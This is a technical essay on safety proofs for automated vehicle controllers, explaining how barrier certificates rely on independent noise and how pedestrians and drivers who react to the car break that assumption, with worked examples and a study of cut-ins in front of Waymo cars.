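# Safety verification when other agents react to the controller

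## Closed-loop safety proofs and the random disturbances they assume

Safety verification is the part of control engineering that tries to prove, before a machine goes into service, that it will stay out of dangerous states. The machine may be a car, an aircraft, a warehouse robot or a heating system. Its controller, or policy, is the rule that turns what the machine observes into its next action. The controller is now often a neural network, and nobody can tell from a network's weights how it will act in a new situation. Road tests and simulations help, but they can easily miss a fault that appears once in ten million journeys. A proof covers every situation, but only within a mathematical model of the machine and its surroundings.

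A controller's surroundings usually include people and other machines that make their own decisions. Most proofs treat their behavior as part of the random noise. A small example shows most clearly how the noise enters a proof and how much the proof depends on it.

### A car, a crossing and a closed loop

A car drives towards a pedestrian crossing. A woman on the pavement may or may not step out. The state x(t) is the list of numbers that matter at time step t: the car's distance from the crossing, its speed, her position, her walking pace. The controller π reads the state and outputs an action u(t) = π(x(t)), here an amount of braking or acceleration. The next state is

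x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t)).

The function f describes the physics. The last input, w(t), is the disturbance, which is everything that affects the next state but that the controller does not choose. It includes a wet patch of road and the woman's next step. The car is the ego agent, the agent whose safety is being verified.

Replacing u(t) with π(x(t)) leaves the disturbance as the system's only free input. Each action changes the state, and the controller uses the new state to pick its next action. Engineers call this the closed loop, and a safety proof has to be about it. For example, hard braking may be harmless at one speed and cause a skid at another, and the controller's earlier actions determine the speed at which it brakes.

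Pedestrians have been a stock example in this literature for years. In *Control of Probabilistic Systems under Dynamic, Partially Known Environments* (2012), a vehicle must reach the end of a road without hitting a pedestrian, whose movement follows one of two Markov chains depending on whether she means to cross. A Markov chain is a random process that moves between states with fixed probabilities that depend only on its current state. In this model, the state is the cell of the road or pavement the pedestrian occupies, so her next move depends on her own position and not on the car's. *Risk-Aware Autonomous Driving with Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (2024) also uses a Markov chain for the person at the crosswalk.

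### What independence buys

The standard assumption is that w is independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) noise, like successive rolls of a die. "Identically distributed" means that w(0), w(1), w(2) and so on all come from the same probability distribution. "Independent" means that knowing the earlier values, and everything that happened because of them, does not help predict the next one.

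Suppose the car is in state x. Its controller is fixed, so its action is π(x), and the only thing still open is the draw of w. The probability that the next state lands in some set A is therefore

T(A | x) = P( f(x, π(x), w) ∈ A ).

This expression does not depend on the route by which the car reached x, because w is independent of the past, or on the time t, because the distribution of w never changes. The closed loop therefore has the Markov property, which means that given the present state, the past adds no information about the future. The same transition law T applies at every step, and the probability of a path is the product of its one-step probabilities. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) uses this product to analyze a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian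 on the sidewalk. The pedestrian stands still, and the randomness comes from the car's vision system, which may mislabel her at any step, with error rates from a fixed table.

The following example illustrates the law with invented numbers. Let m be the car's safety margin, the gap in metres that would remain if it braked as hard as it could from now on. At each step the margin grows by one metre with probability 0.8. With probability 0.2 it shrinks by one metre, because the woman steps further out or the tyres slip. The car hits her if m reaches 0, and the encounter is over if m reaches 3.

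The quantity of interest is the reach-avoid probability, the chance of reaching a target set (m = 3) without first entering an unsafe set (m = 0). A plain safety probability is just the chance of never entering the unsafe set. Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2026), in *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems*, write out the usual way to compute the reach-avoid probability, working backwards from the deadline. The value is 1 in the target set and 0 in the unsafe set. Anywhere else, it is 0 if no steps remain, and otherwise it is the average, under T, of the value one step later.

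With one step left, the car's value is 0.8 at m = 2 and 0 at m = 1, since the target is then two metres away. The value at m = 1 rises to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 with two steps left and about 0.74 with four. With no deadline, it is 0.762, so a car that starts with one metre to spare has a 76.2% chance of reaching the target and a 23.8% chance of colliding. All of these values are averages weighted by the same probabilities, 0.8 and 0.2.

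### Bounding the risk with one function

This table has four rows. A real car's state is a handful of continuous quantities, and a grid fine enough to cover them grows exponentially with their number. The main way round the problem is to look for a single function of the state that bounds the risk everywhere. Its names include barrier certificate and supermartingale certificate. In the form that Oumer, Murali and Zamani (2025), in *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, give as the standard one, the function V must satisfy these conditions:

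- V(x) ≥ 0 in every state;
- V(x) ≥ 1 in every unsafe state;
- from every state that is not unsafe, the expected value of V one step later is at most V(x).

If such a V exists, the probability that a car starting from x0 ever becomes unsafe is at most V(x0).

The proof is short. Let τ be the first time the car enters an unsafe state, with τ infinite if it never does. Follow the value of V along the journey and freeze it at time τ. Call the frozen process M(t), so that M(0) = V(x0). Before τ the last condition keeps the expected next value of M at or below its present value, and after τ nothing moves. A process of this kind is a supermartingale. Averaging over all journeys, one step at a time, gives E[M(t)] ≤ V(x0) for every t. On any journey that has turned unsafe by time t, M(t) is at least 1, and on all the others it is at least 0. So the expected value of M(t) is at least the probability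 of having become unsafe by time t:

P(τ ≤ t) ≤ E[M(t)] ≤ V(x0).

The right-hand side does not depend on t, so the bound holds for all future time. *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces the method to Ville's inequality, a classical result about non-negative supermartingales.

The Markov property does its work in the middle of this argument. The condition on V concerns the average over w from a given state, while M needs the average given the whole journey so far. Under i.i.d. noise the two are the same number. (A pedestrian who reacts to the car can pull them apart.)

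For the car at the crossing, V(m) = (1/4)^m will do. It is never negative, and it equals 1 at m = 0. One step later its expected value is

0.8 × (1/4)^(m+1) + 0.2 × (1/4)^(m−1) = (0.2 + 0.8) × (1/4)^m = V(m),

so it does not rise on average. With one metre in hand the probability of a collision is at most 25%, and with two metres at most 6.25%. The exact figures are 23.8% and 4.8%. The bound is a little loose because this V takes no account of the encounter ending at three metres.

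The certificate depends on the assumption that the margin shrinks with probability 0.2. If the probability is in fact 0.3, the expected next value of V is 1.375 times the present one, so the last condition fails and the 25% figure is no longer justified. For a car that starts with one metre of margin and has no finishing point, the chance of a collision is then 3/7, or 43%.

### Certificates for neural controllers

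Finding V is the hard part for a real system, and the favoured approach is to train a second neural network to be V. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) introduced the version that covers reaching a target as well as avoiding danger. It scales V differently, so that V is at most 1 in the starting states and at least 1/(1−p) in the unsafe ones, where p is the success probability to prove. Outside the target, V must fall by some fixed amount per step on average wherever it is still below 1/(1−p). Since V cannot be negative, it cannot fall forever, so eventually either the car reaches the target or V climbs to 1/(1−p). The supermartingale bound limits the chance of that climb to 1−p.

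The search alternates between a learner, which trains a candidate V, and a verifier, which tests the conditions at the points of a grid. The verifier uses a bound on how steeply V, the controller and the physics can change (a Lipschitz constant) to extend the result to all the states in between. Points where a condition fails go back to the learner as counterexamples. Proving a higher probability of safety takes more computation. To prove 99.9999% safety, V has to rise from 1 to a million between the starting states and the unsafe ones, and a function that steep needs a very fine grid. In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) instead train the logarithm of V, which only has to rise from 0 to about 14. This change and tighter Lipschitz bounds let them verify neural controllers at the 99.9999% level.

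The verifier cannot compute the expected next value of V exactly, so it divides the range of the noise into cells, takes the worst value of V within each cell, and weights it by the probability that the noise falls there. These probabilities come from the assumed distribution, and they are the only information about wind, road surface or pedestrians that enters the check, apart from whatever f contains.

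A bound of this kind can also be far too pessimistic. Oumer and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which the state halves at each step, plus a small normally distributed disturbance with standard deviation 0.05. The state starts between 2 and 2.3, and the unsafe band runs from 1.6 to 1.9. The first step takes the state to about 1.15 or lower, nine standard deviations clear of the band, so the system is effectively safe. Yet the best degree-three polynomial certificate proves only that the probability of safety is at least 0.6%. The bound rises to 10.8% at degree six and 38.9% at degree ten. A weak bound may therefore reflect the search for V rather than the machine. Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026) note more generally, in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, that failing to find a certificate permits no conclusion about safety.

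A safety guarantee over an unlimited time horizon can also be uninformative. Cao and colleagues consider a system that must stay inside a bounded region despite normally distributed noise. Because such noise is occasionally enormous, the system eventually leaves the region with probability 1, so the best possible lower bound on the probability of staying safe forever is zero. A finite time horizon makes a useful bound possible. Mazouz and colleagues use a different certificate function for each number of steps remaining, allow each function some slack, and subtract the total slack from the probability they can guarantee.

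### Guarantees from past prediction errors

Another family of methods uses recorded prediction errors instead of a specified distribution for w. Suppose software in the car predicts where a pedestrian will be one second from now, and the prediction error is the distance between that point and her actual position. Split conformal prediction takes n recorded encounters that were not used to train the predictor, computes the error in each and sorts them. To get a bound that holds with probability at least 1−α, it takes the error ranked (n+1)(1−α), rounded up, counting from the smallest. With 99 encounters and α = 0.05, that is the 95th. If this error is 0.6 metres, the car keeps clear of a circle of that radius around each predicted position. The guarantee, called coverage, is that the next error stays within the bound with probability at least 95%, averaged over the possible sets of recorded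 encounters as well as over the new one. It requires the old and new encounters to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution is the same in whatever order they are listed. I.i.d. data are always exchangeable. Under exchangeability, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, as the proof in *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) sets out, and 95 of those ranks lie within the bound. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states that the result holds even for a model that fits the data extremely badly, though the bound is then wide. But the recorded errors must be representative of those the car will meet in use, a condition that *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) spells out.

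### Still the standard assumption

Recent papers still assume i.i.d. disturbances. Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control*, extend certificates to a much wider class of requirements, such as returning to a target infinitely often, and draw each disturbance "independently from the previous samples". The comparison by Cao and colleagues covers several rival sets of conditions on V, all for i.i.d. disturbances. Xue (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Continuous Barrier-like Conditions for Discrete-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification*, shows when a certificate must exist for a system that is safe enough, again with i.i.d. disturbances.

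Learning the noise from data does not by itself remove the assumption. In *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems*, Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues (2026) estimate transition probabilities from recorded moves without knowing the physics or the noise distribution. They still require noise that is i.i.d. over time and, at each step, "independent of the initial state and the state and control history". If the noise includes the pedestrian's steps at the crossing, this requirement rules out a pedestrian whose next step depends on how the car has been braking.

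Leon and Kara (2026) call i.i.d. noise the standard assumption and relax it in *Discrete-Time Stochastic Control Beyond i.i.d. Noise*, letting each disturbance depend on all the earlier ones, as happens in wireless networks. The physical state is then no longer enough to predict the next one. They restore the Markov property by adding to the state a running estimate of the noise, inferred from past states and actions, and they show that a limited window of history works nearly as well when the influence of old noise fades fast enough. The noise in their model still depends only on past noise, so the controller's actions never affect it.

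The field's teaching examples also treat people as noise. *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Lavaei, Soudjani and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the area, illustrates its methods with a heated room. The room's temperature depends on the heater, the outside temperature and a normally distributed i.i.d. term representing the weather and the users' actions. This term includes users' reactions to the heater, such as opening a window because it has made the room too warm.

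## What makes a disturbance reactive, and which step of the proof it breaks

The woman at the crossing can see the car. If it slows down, she may take that as an invitation to step out, and if it keeps its speed she may wait. Noise with a fixed distribution cannot represent either response. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, therefore give the other agent an equation of its own:

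x(t+1) = fX(x(t), u(t)),

y(t+1) = fY(y(t), x(t), u(t), ν(t)).

From here on, x is the car's own state and y is the woman's position and speed. The last input, ν (nu), is her private randomness, which is anything that affects her next step but does not come from the car, such as her mood or where she wants to go. Her movement is a reactive disturbance if it depends on the car's state, action or policy. If she ignores the car, x and u drop out of the second equation and her movement is ordinary noise again.

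### The same pedestrian and a different controller

A simulator can test for reaction directly. It runs an encounter with controller π and stores the values of ν, then repeats the encounter from the same starting point with the same values of ν and a different controller π′. If the woman's path changes, she was reacting, because only the controller differed.

The simulated pedestrian in Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues' experiments is clearly reactive by this test. She walks at a steady speed of 0.5 and also moves away from the car at a speed of 1/(d² + 1), where d is the distance between them. Each time step lasts 0.1, so a car at distance 1 shifts her by an extra 0.05 per step and a car at distance 3 by only 0.01. The random part of her step has a standard deviation of about 0.016, so two controllers that pass her at different distances will produce visibly different paths from the same noise.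 Comparing two controllers under one noise sequence also allows a proof that her reaction is bounded. Her path can change by at most a constant times the largest change in the car's actions, and the constant is zero if she ignores the car.

We can't rerun a real street to see what drivers would have done if the car had acted differently. Suppose the records show that drivers let a merging car in half the time, whether or not it signals. This could be because half of drivers always yield and the rest never do, or because half yield only to cars that signal and the rest only to cars that don't. Both explanations fit the records, but the signal affects every driver in the second and none in the first. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, treat this as a general problem: many causal models fit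 the same transition probabilities but predict different outcomes for an action that wasn't taken. Without extra assumptions, their bounds on the probability of such an outcome are often useless, running from 0 to 1.

One assumption that does settle the matter, given in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual-Based Data Augmentation* (2020), is that for any given state and action, the next state always rises, or always falls, with the noise. This would hold if the noise were a driver's patience and a more patient driver always left more room. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes how to use a causal model once an analyst has chosen one. The analyst infers from a recorded journey which values of the noise are plausible, holds them fixed and simulates the new policy. The accuracy of the result depends on the chosen model.

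A safety proof needs only the probability of each next state given the present state and action. For a single decision by a new driver, that probability is 50% in both stories about merging, so the proof works without establishing which story is true. Engineers can estimate such probabilities by switching at random between two controllers and comparing how people move. The test with fixed noise is stricter than the proof requires, because it also detects reactions that leave every probability unchanged.

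### When engineers know the reaction rule

A reaction is easiest to handle when it follows a fixed rule that the engineers know. They can then include the other agent's state y in the full state s = (x, y), whose next value depends on s, the action and ν. If ν is i.i.d., the closed loop is Markov again, and all the usual methods apply as long as the transition probabilities include the reaction.

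The earlier safety margin example shows what happens if they don't. The certificate V(m) = (1/4)^m, built for a margin that shrinks in 20% of steps, limited the collision risk to 25% for a car with a one-metre margin. Now suppose the tyres never slip, and the woman steps further out only when the car brakes, with probability 1/3 each time. The car brakes only when its margin is down to one metre.

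A third of encounters now end in a collision on the first step. In the other two thirds, the margin grows to two metres and then to three, which ends the encounter. On average, an encounter lasts 5/3 steps and the margin shrinks 1/3 times, so it still shrinks in exactly 20% of all recorded steps. The old noise model has the right frequency, but the true collision risk is 33.3%, well above the certified maximum. The certificate is easy to repair here because the margin alone determines whether the car brakes. A function equal to 1 at zero metres, 1/3 at one metre and 0 beyond that satisfies all the conditions for a certificate and gives the correct risk of 33.3%.

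### When engineers have to learn the rule

Usually nobody knows the rule in advance, and records show it only for situations the old controller produced. In the example, the car always brakes at one metre and never at two, so nobody can tell from the records whether the woman responds to the braking or to the short margin.

Suppose the manufacturer switches to a more cautious controller that also brakes at two metres, and nothing else about the encounter changes. If she responds to the margin, the risk stays at 33.3%. If she responds to braking, she now steps out a third of the time at both distances, and the risk rises to 3/7, or 42.9%. No amount of data from the old controller would distinguish these cases, because that controller never braked at two metres.

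Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, study the same difficulty with an AI that suggests treatments for a patient with sepsis and a clinician who can override them. A different suggestion might have led to a better outcome only because it would have made the clinician step in. The researchers give each agent's action its own noise variable to measure how much of a suggestion's effect on the outcome passes through the clinician. They also consider a clinician who ignores the suggestions and takes over whenever the patient is critical. Even this clinician may behave differently under a different AI, because earlier treatments affect whether the patient becomes critical.

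### When the other agent responds to the policy

A pedestrian who regularly uses the crossing may learn over several weeks that one make of car always stops. She then steps out in front of it sooner than in front of other cars, even when they are at the same distance and behaving the same way. The distribution of her behavior therefore depends on the policy π, and Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues write it as D(π).

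Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, gives an exact version and mentions human drivers who adapt to a self-driving car as an example. The other agent's policy in encounter t is

g(t) = R(π(t−m+1), …, π(t)),

where R is a fixed function and m is the number of recent encounters that the agent remembers. If the car keeps the same policy for m encounters, the response settles down. Until then it can change from one encounter to the next even though the car's controller does not.

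*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as something that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. This definition helps to show who belongs in this group. The regular would stop stepping out if cars stopped braking for her, but a barrier that a sensor lowers when a car approaches would keep coming down whatever effect that had.

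Safety improvements can cause this kind of change. In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny and Dixit (2025) describe a robot whose planner initially ignores errors in predicting others' movements. Its engineers record some encounters, use them to calculate a safety distance and add it to the planner. The other agents then react to the new planner, so the recorded errors no longer represent the errors in predicting their movements. Binny and Dixit call this an endogenous distribution shift. Recalibrating after each change is one remedy, but it only works under certain conditions.

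The search for a certificate can have the same problem. The algorithm of Žikelić and colleagues can adjust the controller and V together, but it checks every version against the same specified noise distribution. If people respond to the controller, each adjustment to it may change the distribution that the check should use.

Replaying recorded traffic to a new controller does not solve this problem, because the recorded traffic was reacting to the old controller. In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) object on similar grounds to a standard performance measure for learning algorithms. The measure pairs a new sequence of actions with an opponent's reactions to the old one, as if the player had made the new moves in secret, which they point out could never happen.

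### Other noise that is not i.i.d.

Several other kinds of disturbance violate the i.i.d. assumption but don't depend on the controller, so they stay the same when it changes. For example, one gust of wind makes another more likely, and a camera's error rate changes as daylight fades. Engineers need to distinguish these disturbances from reactions because the remedies differ.

Noise that depends on the machine's own position is closer to a reaction. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that starts 10 units from its target and moves 0.01 units forwards or backwards at each step. On flat ground it slips backwards with probability 1/4, and a simple certificate proves that it reaches the target with probability 1. A slope between positions 3 and 7 makes slipping more likely, most of all at position 5. On the steepest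 slope the example allows, the robot always slips at position 5, so it can't get past that point to reach the target.

The slope does not react to the robot, but a controller that took another route would meet different slips. To distinguish this from a person who responds to the policy, we can compare two controllers when they are in the same state and choose the same action. The slope is equally slippery for both, but the person who regularly uses the crossing may still treat them differently.

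| Disturbance | With the same randomness and a new controller | What the proof needs |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated noise (gusts) | No change | Recent noise in the state |
| Drifting noise (fading daylight) | No change | The time in the state and a model of the drift |
| State-dependent noise (a slope) | Changes only if the machine goes elsewhere | Probabilities that depend on position |
| Agent with a known rule | Changes, unless state and action match | The other agent in the state |
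| Agent with an unknown rule | Changes, unless state and action match | The same, plus data or limits for new situations |
| Agent that responds to the policy | Can change even if state and action match | A separate distribution for each policy |

A shared cause can also look like a reaction. In fog, the car may misjudge its lane more often and other drivers may swerve more, so the two tend to happen together without either reacting to the other. Changing the controller would not affect the swerving, and adding visibility to the state accounts for the correlation.

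### The line that fails

All of these disturbances do their damage at the same point in the proof. Let s(t) be the full state and h(t) the whole history up to time t, and let w be the disturbance, including the other agent's next move. The expected next value of the certificate is

E[V(s(t+1)) | h(t)] = ∫ V(f(s(t), u(t), w)) P(dw | h(t), u(t)).

The right-hand side averages V over the possible disturbances, weighted by their probabilities given the history h(t) and the car's current action u(t). This line is always true. The proof then replaces P(dw | h(t), u(t)) with a fixed distribution μ(dw), which depends on neither the history nor the action. The appendix of Žikelić and colleagues does this where it replaces an expectation given the first t states with an expectation over noise drawn from their specified distribution. This replacement is valid for i.i.d. noise, but not for a woman who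 steps out when the car brakes, because her behavior depends on the car's action.

The rest of the proof is unaffected. The verifier may have checked correctly that V does not rise on average under μ, and the inequality that turns this into a bound on risk is a theorem. But the average under μ is no longer the average the car experiences. In the margin example, V is 0.25 at one metre, and its expected next value under the noise model is also 0.25. With the woman's actual reaction, the expected next value is 2/3 × 1/16 + 1/3 × 1 = 0.375.

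Giacobbe and colleagues propose to watch for this failure once the machine is in service. Their monitor starts with one unit of imaginary money and repeatedly bets that V will rise by more than the certificate allows. While the certificate's condition holds, no betting strategy can make money on average. The monitor raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 1/δ (20 units for δ = 5%), so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ. An alarm is evidence that the condition has failed, but the cause could be either a steeper slope or a driver who has started to take advantage of the car.

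### Two events of two percent

Suppose a car is exposed in 2% of its time steps, meaning it would have no room to respond if someone cut in. Another car cuts in during 2% of steps. If the two events are independent, the probability of danger in any one step is 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or 0.04%. Now suppose the other driver watches for gaps and cuts in exactly when the car is exposed. He still cuts in during 2% of steps, but every cut-in is dangerous, so the probability of danger is 2%.

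Over 100 steps, treated as independent of one another, the chance of at least one dangerous step is

- 1 − 0.9996^100 ≈ 3.9% if exposure and cut-ins are independent;
- 1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 86.7% if they always coincide.

The noise model would look accurate in both cases if we checked only how often each event occurs. The difference would show in a record of how often they occur together. In 10,000 steps, the two events would coincide about four times if they were independent, but about 200 times with the opportunist. However, that record describes exposure under the current controller, and a new controller may be exposed at other moments and in other ways.

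The second figure is an extreme case for two reasons. First, few drivers time their moves that perfectly. If a driver cuts in during 10% of exposed steps instead of 2%, and slightly less often otherwise, the chance of danger is 0.2% per step and about 18% over 100 steps. Second, dangerous steps may cluster in a few journeys. If they all fell in 2% of journeys, the other 98% would contain no danger, even with the opportunist on the road.

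For any two events, whatever the connection between them,

P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B)).

The two sides are equal when the rarer event never happens without the other. Assuming independence can therefore underestimate the joint probability by a factor of up to 1/max(P(A), P(B)), which is 50 here. The possible error grows as the events become rarer. An argument for 99.9999% safety, the level Badings and colleagues reach in their experiments, might assume that two one-in-a-thousand events are independent. If those events always happened together, the risk would be one in a thousand instead of one in a million.

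Reactions can also make the road safer than the model predicts. A courteous driver can cut in during 2% of steps but never while the car is exposed, so the danger is zero. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues saw something similar with simulated quadrotors (small drones with four propellers). The five other drones had learned in training to avoid collisions, and the drone under test stayed safe in every run with each of the four methods used to set its safety distance. They attribute this to the other drones' training, which also kept the shift in behavior small when the controller changed. To know which effect dominates on real roads, researchers need to measure how drivers react to automated cars.

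### From reaction to an invalid certificate

Put in order, the argument against the i.i.d. certificate runs as follows:

1. The bound on risk holds if the expected value of V never rises, given everything that has happened so far.
2. The verifier checks this using one fixed distribution for the disturbance.
3. The disturbance includes an agent that reacts to the car.
4. In some state that the car can reach, the reaction makes the true distribution of the disturbance differ from the fixed one.
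5. In such a state, the difference is enough to make the expected value of V rise.

The proof therefore does not establish its bound, but this does not show that the car is dangerous, since another certificate might still prove the same bound.

The first two premises describe the method, and the next two are plausible wherever people can see the car. The fifth is the most open to dispute, because a courteous agent may lower V and many certificates have some slack to tolerate a small change in the distribution. But the proof requires its condition to hold at every state where V has to fall, so anyone who relies on the certificate must show that reactions never use up the slack, and matching the overall frequency of cut-ins cannot show this.

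Someone who accepts all five premises can still object that the engineers left something out of the model's state, and this is the strongest objection. If the woman reacts to the car's braking, the state should include braking, and if she remembers the last ten seconds, it should include those too. In the extreme case the state can contain the entire history, and then any process has the Markov property. On this view, reactive agents are no threat to probabilistic verification.

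This reply works when the state contains everything the agent reacts to, the engineers know the rule it follows, and that rule stays the same when the controller changes. The margin example met all three conditions, and its correct certificate took one line. Another automated vehicle with published, fixed software might meet them too.

Adding variables to the state can also be impractical, even when it is correct in principle. Arora and colleagues note that giving each possible history its own state makes the number of states grow exponentially with the agent's memory. Five levels of braking and a memory of ten steps give almost ten million histories, not counting positions and speeds. Some of the added variables may also be unobservable. A driver's impatience can be part of the state even though no sensor measures it, but the certificate then bounds the risk separately for each level of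 impatience. Getting an overall bound requires either taking the worst level or having a distribution of impatience among drivers.

Enlarging the state does not supply a missing rule either. The old car never braked at two metres at the crossing, so adding its full history to the state still leaves the woman's response to such braking unknown. The Markov property guarantees that the enlarged state has one transition law, but the verifier still has to know that law.

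The reply is weakest against agents that respond to the policy. If engineers know how such an agent learns, they can add its memory to the state and prove safety over a long series of encounters. If they don't know, they might try adding π itself. But π is constant for any one controller, so adding it doesn't affect whether the Markov property holds, and the transition law for a new controller remains unknown until people have had time to get used to it. A theorem by Arora makes this precise, using an enlarged state that contains the complete histories of both players. He splits the rule that updates this state into a physical part, which is the same for every controller, and the opponent's response, which still depends on π.

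## How road users change their behaviour around automated cars

Traffic recordings show at best how people responded to the controller in use at the time, and even that is easy to misread. A driver who slows down just after an automated car does may be reacting to the car, or both may be slowing for the same reason, such as fog.

### Seeing a car brake and making it brake

Suppose an automated car and a human driver approach a traffic light in neighbouring lanes. The light is red half the time. Each brakes with probability 0.9 at red and 0.1 at green, and neither reacts to the other. A prediction program learns from thousands of recorded approaches, but its input does not include the colour of the light.

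When the automated car brakes, the light is red in 90% of cases, so

P(driver brakes | car brakes) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

When the car does not brake, the same calculation gives 0.18. Both forecasts are correct for the recordings. But a planner that wants to change lanes could conclude that touching the brakes will make the driver slow down too, and count on the gap. To find the real effect, the engineers have to make the car brake whatever the light is. Causal inference writes this as do(car brakes):

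P(driver brakes | do(car brakes)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

Forcing the car to keep going also gives 0.5, so the car has no influence. Adding the color of the light to the input would fix this error, but nobody can list every cause that two drivers share. The planner in *Interactive Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Dense Traffic* (2019) predicts what a driver would do if the automated car were absent and attributes any difference from that prediction to the automated car. This is a deliberate simplification, since a real driver may be braking for someone three cars ahead.

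*Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues, 2021) describes models that predict the paths of other road users from a complete future path for the automated car. A planner can then compare the forecasts for several possible paths. *Interventional Behavior Prediction* (Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka, 2022) shows that this kind of forecast can be dangerously wrong even when no outside factor influences both cars.

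In one simulation, two cars are each 15 metres from the point where their paths cross. The human drives at 8 metres per second and the robot car at 5, so the human should get there first, but the robot car accelerates hard. The conditional forecast predicts that the human always yields and the cars never collide. When the researchers simulated the manoeuvre, some humans kept going and some runs ended in a collision. The humans who did yield began slowing much later than forecast.

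The forecast fails because drivers in the training data also react to each other. A driver can usually accelerate through a crossing only if the other driver lets them, so a completed aggressive path is evidence that the other driver yielded. Conditioning the forecast on an aggressive plan for the robot car therefore makes the human seem more likely to yield, as if the human knew the plan in advance. Tang and colleagues instead make the forecast for each moment depend only on what the car has done up to then, as the transition law in a safety proof does.

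Researchers tested whether a leading prediction model, Trajectron++, wrongly uses the car's later path to forecast what other road users do earlier. They split the car's six-second future path into three parts and measured how much each improved the forecast for the first two seconds. The last four seconds should not have helped, but they contributed about 60% as much as the first two. Blocking the faulty connection cut their contribution to almost exactly zero. On one standard score, it also reduced the improvement from knowing the car's path from 13.4% to 4.8%. A benchmark that rewards accuracy on recorded data can therefore favour the model with the fault. The researchers did not test how many collisions the fault would cause on the road.

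Drivers anticipate what others will do, and the method in *Prediction by Anticipation* assumes that they move partly in response to those expectations. They can base their expectations only on what they have already seen, such as an indicator light or a car edging forward, and the state can include those cues. Forecasts must also account for the interaction between drivers. *M2I* (2022) gives the example of a left-turning driver who slows to keep a safe distance from another car, which a separate forecast for each car would easily miss.

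### What replayed traffic leaves out

Replaying recorded traffic to a new controller is nevertheless a common test, known as log replay. Its results can be wrong in either direction.

Suppose the recorded car drove at a steady 15 metres per second, with another car 20 metres behind it at the same speed. In the replay, the new controller brakes for a pedestrian at 3 metres per second squared, while the car behind keeps its recorded speed and hits the front car after 3.7 seconds. This crash would probably not happen on the road, because a real driver who reacted within a second and braked equally hard would stop at least five metres short.

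Replaying recorded traffic can also miss a real danger. Suppose the old controller followed the car ahead at 10 metres and the new one leaves 25. Nobody cut in during the recording because there was no room, so nobody cuts in during the replay. On the road, drivers may repeatedly cut into the larger gap. A replay can therefore miss real collisions as well as show false ones, and these errors need not cancel out, so its collision count is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the real number.

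Replaying recorded traffic is reasonable when the new controller stays close to the recorded path, or when testing whether the cameras detect a pedestrian. Simulators can instead give the other drivers rules for reacting, but the results are only as accurate as those rules. Writing accurate rules requires evidence about what people do around automated cars.

### Cutting in front of a Waymo car

*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) is the largest comparison so far of how drivers cut in front of automated and human-driven cars. It uses the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of traffic scenes recorded by the robotaxi company's cars. In 25,906 scenes of about nine seconds each, the researchers' software found 706 cases of a human driver cutting in front of the Waymo car and 3,172 of one cutting in front of another human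 driver.

| Measure when the driver enters the lane | In front of the Waymo car | In front of a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap (95% confidence interval) | 7.58 m (7.43–7.80) | 9.57 m (9.14–9.99) |
| Gap under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Gap of 5 to 10 m | 58.9% | 37.4% |
| Median speed of the car cutting in | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |
| Median speed advantage over the car behind | 6.9 km/h | 3.8 km/h |

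The two-metre difference between the medians is very unlikely to be chance (p = 6 × 10⁻⁸), but the two groups overlap heavily, and the standardized difference is usually considered small (Cohen's d = 0.22). In a random pair of cut-ins, one from each group, the one in front of the Waymo car would have the shorter gap about 57% of the time. The difference remained, at 7.51 against 9.25 metres, when Alhuraish and colleagues kept only cases where the car behind was travelling at 40 to 65 km/h.

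The comparison of cut-ins is described as paired, but it does not match each cut-in with a similar one. All the events come from the same pool of scenes, and the human drivers in the comparison could be up to 75 metres from the Waymo car, perhaps in denser traffic. The recordings also contain only the gaps that drivers took. To learn whether people are more willing to take a short gap in front of a Waymo car, we would also need the gaps they turned down.

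The speeds make the short gaps look less alarming. Alhuraish and colleagues subtract the speed of the car behind from the speed of the car cutting in, so a positive value means that the car in front is pulling away, although they write that drivers approach the Waymo car at a higher closing speed. At 6.9 km/h, a 7.6-metre gap grows to more than 11 metres in two seconds if both cars hold their speed. The growing gaps also explain why the researchers could calculate a time to collision for only 61 of the 706 cases.

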